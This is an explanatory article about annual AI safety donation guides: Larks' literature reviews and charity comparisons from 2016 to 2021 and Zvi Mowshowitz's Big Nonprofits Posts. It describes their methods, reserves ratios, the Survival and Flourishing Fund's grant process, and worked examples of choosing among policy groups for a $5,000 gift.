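# Annual AI safety donation guides: Larks' reviews and Zvi Mowshowitz's Big Nonprofits Posts

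## What the guides are for and when they appeared

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Much of the work happens at nonprofits that depend on donations. Two writers have published long guides that compare these nonprofits to help readers decide where to give. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*.

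### The donor's problem

Much of the work that AI safety donations fund is published as technical papers. A donor with $5,000 to give and a job unrelated to AI couldn't get through all the papers published each year, and might not understand the ones they read. Larks read them for six years and still admitted to not following some of the mathematics. Someone giving $5,000 also can't easily ask a research director for an interview. Financial information is also incomplete. In 2021 Larks could get no financial figures from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, because the university had apparently banned it from fundraising.

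The hardest problem for donors, which more time would not solve, is measuring what an AI safety group achieves. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, can estimate how many years of life a charity adds for a given sum, and an investor can look at profits. But nobody can observe how much a paper or policy briefing lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, so any comparison between AI safety groups rests on judgement, as Larks conceded in the first review.

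Small donors also give alongside much larger funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Under its old name, it issued calls for proposals that covered AI governance and efforts to bring more people into the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), created largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, appoints recommenders who assess applicants and say how much each should get. This process directs millions of dollars, as Mowshowitz (2024) explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes grants, many to individuals. Longterm Wiki lists one of about $13,000 for six months of translating AI safety texts into Russian.

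These funders change what a gift does. Suppose a research group needs $1 million for next year and has $500,000 in the bank, enough to operate for six months (its "runway"). Coefficient Giving plans to cover the other $500,000. A donor then gives $5,000.

If the large funder goes ahead as planned, the extra $5,000 brings the group's total to $1,005,000. Its value depends on what the group can do with $1,005,000 that it could not have done with $1 million. This is the value of the marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar an organisation receives. It may well be lower than the average value of a dollar in the first million, which paid for the founders and the strongest researchers.

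But the large funder may notice the gift and trim its grant to $495,000, leaving the group with what it would have had anyway. This is an example of funging, in which one donor's gift leads another funder to give less, so the recipient gains little. Coefficient Giving can spend the $5,000 elsewhere, but the donor's choice of this group over another has made no difference. How often this happens is disputed. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, written by an Open Philanthropy employee in a personal capacity, rejected the "semi-popular belief" that gifts in this area merely funge with those of major donors.

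Marginal thinking can also go wrong when every donor judges groups by what the next dollar would buy. A group that funds its best project first can then look worse than one that leaves its best project short of money, because it has only lesser work left to offer. Mowshowitz objects to donors who reward groups for leaving their best project underfunded, and to those who give only when a project would otherwise be in trouble. He also wants some money to go to people for exceptional work they have already done.

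### Two authors and eight editions

When Larks started in 2016, existing evaluations looked at single organisations without comparing them. Open Philanthropy had reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, and had given it $500,000 despite finding much to criticise. The review did not compare MIRI with other possible recipients. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had publicly explained why he was donating to MIRI, but he also said little about the alternatives. Larks wanted someone to compare the organisations, preferably someone else. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the annual tradition to 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area.

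Larks publishes mostly on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Besides the reviews, Larks has written there about thresholds for regulating the scaling of AI and about a bill on the wellbeing of future generations. In *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks (2020) likened the reviewer's job to GiveWell's in global health. The reviews also regularly compare it to the job of a securities analyst, who studies many companies from outside so that investors don't have to. Both comparisons are imperfect, because GiveWell can measure results in life-years and share prices eventually reveal an analyst's mistakes, while a reviewer of AI safety groups has no similar check.

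By 2021, Larks wanted the review to make someone who had ignored the field all year about as well informed, for the purpose of donating, as anyone reasonably could be without interviewing researchers. Larks also worried about concentrated funding. In 2017, Nick Beckstead both managed the LTFF and worked as an officer at Open Philanthropy, which Larks thought probably made him the most important funder of AI safety. Larks granted that Beckstead was probably much the better informed of the two, but still did not want the health of the field to depend on one person. Some readers had no interest in where to donate. One told Larks that the reviews were good for catching up on missed research, and that a beginner could get an overview by picking a dozen papers from each.

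Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers AI extensively, and runs Balsa Research, a small nonprofit whose first target is the repeal of the Jones Act, an American shipping law. His guide grew out of grantmaking for SFF. As a recommender in 2021, he was excited about few applicants. When he served again in 2024, there were more than twice as many applications, and they were better. Mowshowitz wrote that many people "do not know good places to put donations", and until that round he had no great places to recommend either. He therefore published his views on the applicants he rated well. Most of them work on AI, but the guide also covers biological risks, nuclear threats and a few less related causes, including Balsa.

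| Date | Author and title | Published on | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Larks, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | EA Forum | – | The year's papers, set against each organisation's budget |
| December 2017 | Larks, *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | EA Forum | – | Six organisations with their own sections, others in brief; FHI asked Larks not to evaluate it |
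| December 2018 | Larks, *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | EA Forum, LessWrong | – | More groups and wider reading; compares financial reserves with the next year's budget |
| December 2019 | Larks, *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | EA Forum, LessWrong | – | Adds a topic tag to each paper |
| 21 December 2020 | Larks, *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | AI Alignment Forum, EA Forum | 68-minute read | Work from December 2019 to November 2020 |
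| 23 December 2021 | Larks, *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | EA Forum, LessWrong | 73-minute read | Work from December 2020 to November 2021 |
| 2022 and 2023 | No edition | | | |
| 2024 | Mowshowitz, *The Big Nonprofits Post* | His newsletter | About 77,000 characters | Mainly applicants to SFF's 2024 round |
| 2025 | Mowshowitz, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* | His newsletter, with a searchable website | About 98,000 characters | SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds, plus some organisations that applied to neither |
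| 2026 | No edition | | | |

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which appear in the table, are discussion sites that share much of their readership with the EA Forum.

Larks' reviews and Mowshowitz's guides are separate series. Larks started from published papers and Mowshowitz, three years later, from grant applications, and neither used the other's ratings. An organisation that does badly in Larks' 2021 review and well in Mowshowitz's 2024 guide has therefore not necessarily improved. On 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Giving Tuesday*, a shorter update in place of a third guide, so the newest full comparison is a year old. He warned in that comparison that his figures for how much money each group needed might be out of date by the time anyone read them.

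### The gap of 2022 and 2023

On 30 August 2022, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that the reviews would stop after six years, citing a lack of time, conflicts of interest and much better funding of the field by large donors. Larks invited someone else to continue them. One LessWrong reader informally committed to doing so and asked when the next edition would be due. Larks suggested mid-December, in time for the American giving season. Someone at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, later offered to pay Larks for reports on 2022 and 2023. Neither exchange revived the series, and Larks's list of EA Forum posts, which runs to January 2025, contains no further reviews.

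In 2022, Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy launched the Longtermism Fund for donors who wanted to support work on the long-run future without choosing the organisations themselves. A fund of this sort does not give donors a comparison of organisations that they can check.

The closest thing to Larks' survey of research was the 2023 "Shallow review of live agendas". It aimed to list every technical research programme in AI safety that at least one person was still working on, sorted into four families: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to do the safety work, and theory. An entry typically gives some names, an estimate of the number of full-time staff, recent outputs, published critiques and funding where it could be found. The review says that, unlike Larks' reviews, it is not mainly meant to direct donations, and it points would-be donors to the LTFF and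 several other destinations.

The document could still be useful to a donor. Its entry for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, gives a figure of $145,000 for about ten people. For Redwood Research, which tests whether developers could safely use a model that was working against them, it gives $5.3 million for the whole organisation over a year. A donor can use such figures to guess where money is short, but not to tell whether another $5,000 would buy good work. The compilers also left out governance and advocacy entirely. They expected the document to contain more than ten false claims and asked readers to send corrections.

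GiveWiki, a site that collects donation records, set out to advise donors. For *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*, it had evaluators score particular pieces of work against a reference item. One judged a social event at NeurIPS 2022, the machine learning conference, to be about 300 times as impactful as the reference. The group behind the event, AI Safety Events, had very high ratings generally but did not make the top recommendations because GiveWiki had too few records of donations to it.

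The records mattered so much because GiveWiki used them to rank projects, as Drescher (2023) explained in *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*, published on 7 December. GiveWiki scored each donor on the quality of their past giving, then gave each project a support score based on the donations it had received, weighted by the scores of the people and funds that gave them. This was meant to let newcomers borrow the judgement of donors who had chosen well before. The data covered 220 donors and 88 projects. Much of it came from public records of grants by Open Philanthropy, SFF and others, and only 36 donors had supplied their own histories.

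FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center ranked highest, but only narrowly. Twenty-two projects scored between 186 and 213, and Drescher thought the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. A bigger problem was that grants from professional funders had heavily influenced the top three places, so a small donor who followed the ranking would be giving where large funders already gave and where funging is most likely. Drescher acknowledged this and named Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk as groups with nearly the same score and little or no support from professional effective altruist grantmakers. GiveWiki also had too little data to show how much money a project still needed, so readers had to find out for themselves whether their choice was raising funds at all. More than fifty donors, with over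 $700,000 to give between them, still wanted to follow its recommendations.

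## Judging organisations by their published work: Larks' method

Larks judged each AI safety group by comparing what it produced in a year with what it spent. The 2021 review shows the whole procedure.

### From papers to a verdict

Larks began by collecting what each organisation had published between 1 December 2020 and 30 November 2021. If a paper had authors from several organisations, Larks listed it under the first author's organisation. Larks then wrote a paragraph on most of these papers, saying what each did and where it fell short. Each was given one of 21 tags, such as Interpretability, Policy or Forecasting, so that readers could search for one topic across all the organisations.

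Next, Larks emailed the organisations a few simple questions about their finances and about anyone significant who had joined or left. The organisations were much more willing to mention arrivals than departures. At least 22 organisations saw a draft of their own section before publication. Finally, Larks weighed each group's output against its budget and decided where to give.

The entry on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, is a good example of what a reader gets. The paper describes a program that learns by copying a teacher, with limits on the harm it can do while learning. The program keeps several plausible models of the teacher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the teacher choosing it, and asks the teacher the rest of the time. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the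 teacher turns left and a 30% chance that the teacher turns right, while another gives 50% to each. The program then turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks the teacher the remaining 20% of the time. As it learns, the models agree more often and it asks less.

Larks explained the idea in a few sentences and then raised doubts. The learning might be very slow, and the safety guarantee depends on the true model of the teacher being among the plausible ones at the start, which Larks was not sure it would be. Larks also complained that the paper never used the term "mesa-optimisers", meaning trained systems that pursue goals of their own, although a forum post made clear that the work was about them. This made the paper's importance harder to see. Larks still called it excellent, but was judging its ideas and relevance more than its correctness, since Larks did not generally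 check proofs.

Four other papers in the 2021 review earned the same praise. The five came from different organisations: FHI, MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Larks gave to none of them that year, because the case for a donation depended on more than good research. FHI could not fundraise, MIRI had money for about five years, and neither OpenAI nor Open Philanthropy needed small donors. Larks also had the impression that many CSER researchers were not really focused on the long-term future.

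Larks did not use a formula to turn the paragraphs into a score. Larks gave extra credit for work that nobody else was likely to do, such as MIRI's mathematics, and less credit for work that also made AI more capable. Comparing output with budgets mattered most for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of catastrophe. GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017, when MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million, and Larks thought GCRI's output remarkable for the money. A year later, Larks preferred GCRI to CSER because GCRI had a far smaller budget and had not clearly produced less in total.

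### How urgently a group needs money

Comparing a year's papers with a year's spending gives the average value of a dollar, not the marginal one. Larks used the reserves ratio as a rough guide to urgency:

reserves ratio = (cash + promised grants) ÷ next year's budget

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which split off from FHI in 2021, had about $3.5 million in cash and expected it to last two to three years. This implies spending of about $1.2 million to $1.75 million a year, so its cash was two to three times its annual spending. GovAI was not actively seeking donations.

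The table lists it with six other groups from the same review. AI Impacts researches how fast AI is likely to advance. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university research groups with things that universities make difficult, such as hiring engineers. Ought builds tools that split hard questions into easier ones. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

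| Organisation | Cash and promised grants | Planned spending, 2022 | Reserves ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 |
| BERI | $2.4 million | $2 million | 1.2 |
| GCRI | $600,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 |
| Ought | $3.8 million | $2 million | 1.9 |
| GovAI | $3.5 million | $1.2–1.75 million (implied) | 2–3 |
| MIRI | $30 million | $6 million | about 5 |
| CHAI | $11 million | $1.75 million | about 6 |

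Larks was sceptical when a charity said it needed donations because it wanted much more than about 18 months of runway, or reserves of 1.5 times its annual spending. A group that has a year's money in December will also have whatever it raises over the winter. Money in the bank could be paying for work now, at that group or another, and a group with large reserves has less need to convince donors that it is doing well.

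Larks' threshold was lower in 2018, at one year of reserves. A reader pointed out that a charity with one fundraising drive a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year. With 18 months of reserves, it would still have six months to recover from a bad drive. Larks agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable.

Larks called the figures "suggestive only", and the AI Impacts row shows why. The group spent $240,000 in 2021 and planned to spend more than two and a half times as much in 2022. Its $340,000 would have lasted about 17 months at the 2021 rate. A low ratio can therefore mean that a group is short of money or that it has an ambitious plan, and a donor has to judge whether the plan is good. The ratio means very little for some university groups. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford told Larks that runway was not a meaningful idea there, because it had to secure several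 years of funding for every employee.

### Where Larks gave

In 2021 Larks also asked each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded. The LTFF won easily, and the general advice to fund something that seemed underfunded came a distant second. The people answering knew the field's researchers and plans much better than an outsider could, and Larks regarded the result as significant evidence for the LTFF.

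A poll of organisations favours groups that are well known and socially central. Some organisations declined to answer, and those on friendlier terms with Larks were probably more willing to respond. Some may also have favoured the LTFF because they hoped for grants from it, though Larks thought any one group's share of extra LTFF money would be too small to influence its answer. Larks published no vote counts, so readers cannot tell how many organisations supported the result.

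Larks' own choice came at the end of each review in rot13, a code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and can be decoded in seconds. The code was meant to let readers reach their own conclusions first, which Larks strongly recommended. The decoded choices for five of the years are as follows.

| Review | Larks' donations | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller gift to GCRI | FHI's work seemed more certain to be useful, MIRI's harder to replace |
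| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller gift to AI Impacts | MIRI was hard to replace; GCRI did a lot with little money |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI; planned gifts to individual researchers for past work | CHAI's research was good and plentiful; GCRI compared well with CSER |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the LTFF | CHAI and Ought were among the few ways to fund technical work; the LTFF reached small projects |
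| 2021 | The LTFF, with BERI "probably" second | The LTFF supported individual researchers |

The 2021 text says that the choice is not a recommendation, because Larks had so many conflicts of interest.

A reader of the 2017 review asked why Larks had split the money. Matching funds were available for gifts to MIRI but not to GCRI, so the reader thought it would be better to give everything to MIRI that year and everything to GCRI the next.

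The larger change over the years was Larks' shift from favouring research groups to favouring a fund, the LTFF. Larks had seen little point in the LTFF while its manager could also draw on Open Philanthropy's much larger budget. By 2019 four people ran it, and they were backing small projects that individual donors could not easily find. By 2021 many of the groups that Larks thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans. Reading the papers had helped Larks identify good researchers, but it no longer turned up many organisations that needed donations. One reader asked Larks to also name a favourite research group, since that would be useful to large funders and to the LTFF itself.

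### The case for judging from outside

Larks worked mainly from public information. Inside information, in Larks' view, always favours people the evaluator knows socially, and readers cannot check it. The price is ignorance of whatever people discuss in private documents, and Larks told anyone who wanted the inside story to look elsewhere. (Mowshowitz, who read grant applications, had much more of it.)

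The 2021 choice does not fit this principle well. The LTFF's website did not list about eight months of grants, worth some $3.5 million, or several temporary managers. Larks criticised this at length but still gave to the fund, partly because it had privately shared adequate information, which readers could not check.

Larks gave papers more weight than outreach. Papers were easier to measure, since nobody can say which group deserves the credit when public interest in AI safety grows. Larks also believed that progress depends on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work does this best. On this view, interesting problems attract talented people to the field, and solving them gives the field prestige, which attracts more. But several groups in the review hardly publish research, so Larks had much less evidence for judging them. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together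 to do research, seemed valuable to Larks partly because two acquaintances had liked it, though Larks admitted that they were not a random sample.

Many funders look for brilliant people and back them. Larks saw a lot of merit in this but worried that it rewards good talkers and the funder's friends. Larks preferred to look at past results, and thought new groups should get their money from people who know them well, much as start-ups do, and turn to the wider public once they have a record.

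A commenter on the 2016 review thought this was a problem for GCRI, which had never had enough money to show what it could do. A $250,000 donation to GCRI in December 2018 provided a small test. Its spending rose from $140,000 in 2018 to $250,000 in 2019, but Larks found that it published less than the year before. GCRI put this down partly to timing and partly to a new emphasis on quality. Larks gave again in case the timing was to blame, but wanted to see more the following year. One year is too short to settle whether the extra money was well spent.

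In 2018, CSER's executive director said that a jump in the centre's output that year partly reflected earlier work, because most of its first researchers had arrived in 2016 and their papers then had to go through peer review. The director also listed 14 publications that Larks had not covered, although several were about biodiversity and other subjects outside the review's focus on AI.

Larks' most contentious choice was to oppose campaigns aimed at the general public, on the grounds that they probably do more harm than good. Larks argued that governments consult outside experts when they make technical policy, so useful rules on AI will not pass until leading AI researchers agree that they are needed. Public campaigns make that agreement less likely, because researchers may see them as hostility to technology, like the opposition to genetically modified food, and the two sides may harden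 as they did over climate change. Researchers who see safety rules as a burden will also be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the rules may not work. Nuclear power was the only case Larks could think of in which scientists were fairly content with strict safety rules, and many of the people who first raised the alarm about it were scientists.

One reader of the 2016 review replied that this caution makes sense only for someone who thinks things are going fairly well. The reader argued that someone who expects disaster on the current path should accept more risk, and that success would probably require much of the public to understand the danger. The two disagree partly about how bad the outlook is, which Larks' argument does not cover. Larks based the argument on analogies with other technologies and offered it as an impression. It does not count against expert advice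 to governments, and Larks praised the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, as unusually good at bringing researchers' ideas to British officials. The reviews offer little help to donors who favour public campaigns, because Larks did not try to compare the groups that run them.

### Where the method breaks down

Reviewing the past year's papers reveals little about a group that has only just started. The AI company Anthropic, founded in 2021, released its first publication one day too late for that year's review. The omission made no difference because Anthropic did not need donations, but a review could miss a young charity's entire record in the same way.

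This method is harder to apply to secret research. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Larks saw why this might be necessary, since some findings could help people build dangerous AI. But donors who fund secret work on trust may be paying for nothing, while refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to publish things they should keep private. Larks suggested that large donors could inspect the work and vouch for it to small ones, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Larks stopped donating to MIRI after having done so for years.

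In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programmes it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Larks had never given this work much credit and kept the same assessment of MIRI. The outcome supports Larks' refusal to fund research that outsiders could not see, though secret work at another group might turn out better.

OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published plenty of good safety research, but Larks saw no practical way for a small donor to add to it and suggested applying for a job there instead. Larks would have considered AI Safety Camp in 2019 with better knowledge of its finances, and in 2021 ruled out several nonprofits because they disclosed too little.

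Readers may not learn why a group's work matters even from a complete list of its papers. Ought began by testing whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small parts, which might help humans supervise powerful AI. It then turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant. One reader of the 2021 review thought Elicit "really cool" but could not see what it had to do with AI safety. Ought's entry did little to clarify this, since its one paper measured how well AI models classify text in real-world tasks, and Larks had tagged it Capabilities.

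An Ought co-founder replied in the comments with an argument that was not in the main text. Developers can train a system on a whole task from start to finish, or they can break the task into steps that people understand. The second way may be safer, but only if it works as well as the first. Elicit tests this on scientific questions by suggesting smaller questions, finding papers on each, drawing answers from the abstracts and combining them. The co-founder added that better research tools would also help people make good policy on AI. This is a reasonable case for Ought, but it depends on whether breaking tasks into steps can work as well as training on whole tasks, and a count of Ought's papers would not show that.

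Commenters also caught errors. Larks had described SFF as advised by BERI's board of directors, but someone at BERI pointed out that only one person was both an SFF adviser and a BERI board member. The commenter had never taken part in SFF's grant decisions, and said that doing so would be a major conflict of interest because BERI received a lot of money through SFF. Larks corrected the description.

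Larks' conflicts of interest became the most serious problem with the 2021 review. In 2017 Larks had disclosed having friends at most of the groups under review but none at GCRI, and told readers worried about bias to give GCRI extra weight. In 2019 Larks declined to evaluate SFF and Open Philanthropy because of conflicts involving both. By 2021 the conflicts were numerous, and another ethical obligation prevented Larks from disclosing all of them individually, so Larks asked readers to assume that any of the organisations might be affected. This time Larks did evaluate SFF and Open Philanthropy.

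A reader objected that a warning about every group does not help distinguish between them, and proposed marking each conflict as mild or as moderate to strong. Larks had written something similar in an earlier draft but could not even reveal that a conflict with a particular group existed. Readers can check the 2021 summaries against the papers, but they cannot tell whether a conflict affected how Larks compared groups or the decision to give to the LTFF.

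## Judging organisations from inside a grant round: Mowshowitz's method

As a recommender for SFF, Mowshowitz read grant applications, questioned some of the applicants and discussed them with other recommenders. Larks mostly worked without this kind of material. Knowing what Mowshowitz had to do in an SFF round makes his ratings easier to interpret.

### How a round turns opinions into grants

Only applicants with a speculation grant, a smaller award that SFF can approve at any time of year, are sure of a place in the main assessment. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders occasionally add an application without one.

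Jaan Tallinn, who supplies the money, picks the recommenders. In 2021 he looked for a range of views and a mix of new and returning people, and chose partly at random. The recommenders began by declaring their conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about that applicant, but could not join the discussion or fund the applicant.

Each recommender then estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation. In 2021 the software asked for the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those two points. By default the curve was a straight line:

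value of next dollar = value of first dollar × (1 − money already given ÷ most the group could use)

Suppose a recommender gives the first dollar a value of 10 at two groups, one that could use $200,000 and one that could use $1 million. The software funds whichever group's next dollar is worth more. If the money runs out when the value of the next dollar has fallen to 5, the smaller group has received $100,000 and the larger one $500,000. If the smaller group had described a plausible use for $400,000, it would have received $200,000 at the same cut-off. Mowshowitz concluded in 2021 that applicants should ask for a lot of money, although he did not want them to do so.

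The recommenders met several times to discuss disagreements that the software picked out, and kept revising their numbers until a deadline. The software then simulated them taking turns, with each assigning $1,000 to the best remaining use on their own list. Tallinn decided how much each recommender could direct. In 2021 the largest share was about twice the smallest.

An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender more than it needs general agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that this is intentional. That year's recommendations included $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which hopes to build a new city in Africa with better institutions, although two recommenders publicly opposed the grant.

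The 2024 round had twelve recommenders: six on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track. Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track that year and the next. That track emphasises protecting liberties such as free speech and privacy, but its recommenders can fund any eligible applicant. SFF also added a simulated recommender that averages the recommenders' curves, so groups with broad but mild support can also receive funding.

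The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million in 2025, but the track recommended $13.99 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The whole round came to $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). SFF publishes totals for each track but not for each person, so readers cannot check how Mowshowitz divided the money.

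### From the grant round to the guide

In 2021 SFF had more money than its recommenders could find good uses for. Any one of them would have returned a substantial part of the full $9.6 million if given it to distribute, so applicants mostly just had to be good enough to fund. By 2025, many of the groups Mowshowitz liked were growing beyond what SFF could support, and a list for other donors had become more useful.

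For the 2025 guide, Mowshowitz set a higher bar for new entries because the post was already very long. He also somewhat lowered his confidence in groups he had last examined in 2024 and not heard about since. He raised the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which writes research for government officials, to high confidence. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, no longer needed money for the time being. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, had received major funding since the first guide and was already raising money again.

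He also became a little less sceptical of programmes that train newcomers, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have much more money to give away, which would make it easier to pay the people trained. He still thought most donations would be better spent on existing organisations.

Each entry begins with the organisation's focus, its leader, its funding needs and Mowshowitz's confidence level. The leader's name helps donors confirm that they have found the right group, since many have confusing names. The ratings for funding needs and confidence use the same three words, but the words mean different things in each rating.

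| Label | Funding needed | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than about $250,000 could probably cover it | Still a positive assessment, but donors should do more research of their own |
| Medium | Between about $250,000 and $2 million could cover it | Less sure than high; some further research advisable |
| High | Could probably make good use of more than $2 million | Enough information to be confident that it is at least a good pick |

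His comments follow, ranging from a sentence to several paragraphs, and he usually includes a way to donate. He groups organisations by the kind of work they do and does not rank them, except to name Lightcone Infrastructure as his top pick across all categories. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley.

Mowshowitz rated the groups for outside donors, which most affects his ratings of regranting organisations. As a recommender he gave these organisations nothing, because he could fund good work directly, but he considers them a reasonable choice for someone who is giving a small amount and does not want to do much research.

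### Giving $5,000 to AI policy work

Suppose a reader has $5,000 and wants governments to make better rules for AI. The policy section of the 2025 guide has 14 entries, seven of them rated high confidence. To see what the confidence label means, the reader compares one of the seven, the Secure AI Project, with two low-confidence entries: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the London think tank that Larks praised, and SaferAI, which works on European policy.

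| | Secure AI Project | CLTR | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Public safety and security protocols for AI | British policy on extreme AI and biological risks | Safety specifications and EU policy |
| Funding needed | High | High | Medium |
| Confidence level | High | Low | Low |
| SFF recommendation, 2024 | None listed | $1,083,000 | $95,000 |
| SFF recommendation, 2025 | $383,000 | $565,000 | $311,000 |
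| Extra if SFF had $5 million more in 2025 | $110,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 |

Mowshowitz had advised and worked with the Secure AI Project, and had been consistently impressed. Its leader is Nick Beckstead, who managed the LTFF in 2017. The short entry credits the group with results but doesn't name any, so the reader relies mainly on Mowshowitz's experience of working with it.

Mowshowitz's doubts about CLTR are mostly about strategy. He worried that it asks for too little, that it has grown large, and that Britain may not be able to influence other countries. A donor who thinks modest proposals are more likely to become law might count CLTR's modesty in its favour. A contact with experience in the British government spoke well of CLTR, as did others who had looked into it. The Main Track recommended $527,000 of CLTR's $565,000 in 2025, so some other recommenders evidently thought better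 of it than he did.

Mowshowitz rated SaferAI low for another reason. Its previous leader, who had impressed him, left to start a company after the SFF round, and Mowshowitz wanted someone to reassess the group before anyone made a substantial donation. The Freedom Track had recommended $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000 before the change in leadership, so that figure is weak evidence about the group under its new leader.

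The last row of the table comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), for which SFF reran its simulation with a bigger budget. All three groups would have received more, so each probably had room for another $5,000 at the time. CLTR is listed there only under Founders Pledge, the charity that receives its grants, so a donor searching for CLTR would miss it.

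These figures are from 2025, and Mowshowitz did not have time to update the guide in 2026. SFF planned to announce the main recommendations of its 2026 round in September, so readers can check that announcement for newer grants. They can also ask each group who leads it now, how long its funds will last and what it would do with more money.

A donor can also ask about matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025. Tallinn promises to match other people's donations at an agreed rate, up to a limit. SaferAI had $111,000 in pledges and CLTR had $38,000. If SaferAI's pledge were still open at one dollar for each dollar given, a $5,000 gift would bring it $10,000. But if other donors would have used up the pledge anyway, the gift would add only $5,000. The Secure AI Project had no pledge listed. Its speculation grant of $520,000 already exceeded its final recommendation, so it received no further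 money at the end of the round.

A reader with no strong view about Britain or the EU would probably choose the Secure AI Project, if it still needs money. Someone who wants to fund expert advice to governments could reasonably choose CLTR despite its rating. Tax may matter too, because American charities can spend only a limited amount on political activity. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has a separate Action Fund for that work, and Mowshowitz would give to that fund first if tax made no difference to the donor.

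### His advice to donors

Mowshowitz tells readers to use their own theory of impact, meaning their view of which changes would help and how an organisation could bring them about. This matters for his policy ratings, which express high confidence in both CAIS and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). CAIS helped advance SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while Dean Ball, who works at FAI, was perhaps the bill's most important opponent. Mowshowitz values FAI because it can speak to Republicans in their own terms and is strong on regulating computing power. A donor who cares mainly about passing bills like SB 1047 may not want to fund both organisations.

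Mowshowitz thinks the best gifts use local knowledge. Large funders have probably already paid for the most obvious opportunities, and they have often considered and rejected the easily understood ones that remain. But if a donor knows a good researcher whom no large funder has heard of, the work may lack money only because funders don't know about it. The $5,000 might do more there than at any of the 14 policy groups. Larks worried that funding people one knows rewards friends and good talkers, and donors with local knowledge still run that risk. Mowshowitz's advice works best for donors who can judge the work as well as the person.

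He also advises against thinking only about the marginal dollar. He thinks a gift that takes a group slightly over its budget still has some value, because it lets the staff spend less time raising money. He would like more people to receive grants with no conditions. Anonymous donors support his writing this way, and he says he feels no pressure to justify it to them.

Mowshowitz's best example of rewarding past work is Kokotajlo, who gave up what looked like most of his net worth when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely about the company. One reader of the 2024 guide asked what any former employee had revealed in the six months since OpenAI lifted its restrictions. Kokotajlo later contributed a forecast, *AI 2027*, which the US Vice President read and which Mowshowitz thinks greatly improved the debate. But rewarding past work helps mainly by leading other people to expect similar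 rewards, and one small donor can do little to create that expectation.

He suggests that donors do more research for larger gifts, and investigate properly if they are giving a large part of their savings. Small donors should not let the search for the best option stop them from giving. He also encourages donors, especially employees of AI companies, to compare notes with people they trust.

### Weak points and his replies

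Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours in both rounds but still did not have time to seriously investigate every promising application. He listed AI Safety Cape Town because one person whose opinion he values gave it a strong endorsement, and he included the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence without looking at it closely. He gave both a low confidence rating, so readers have some warning. He also asks readers to assume that any group he didn't already know received less attention than it deserved.

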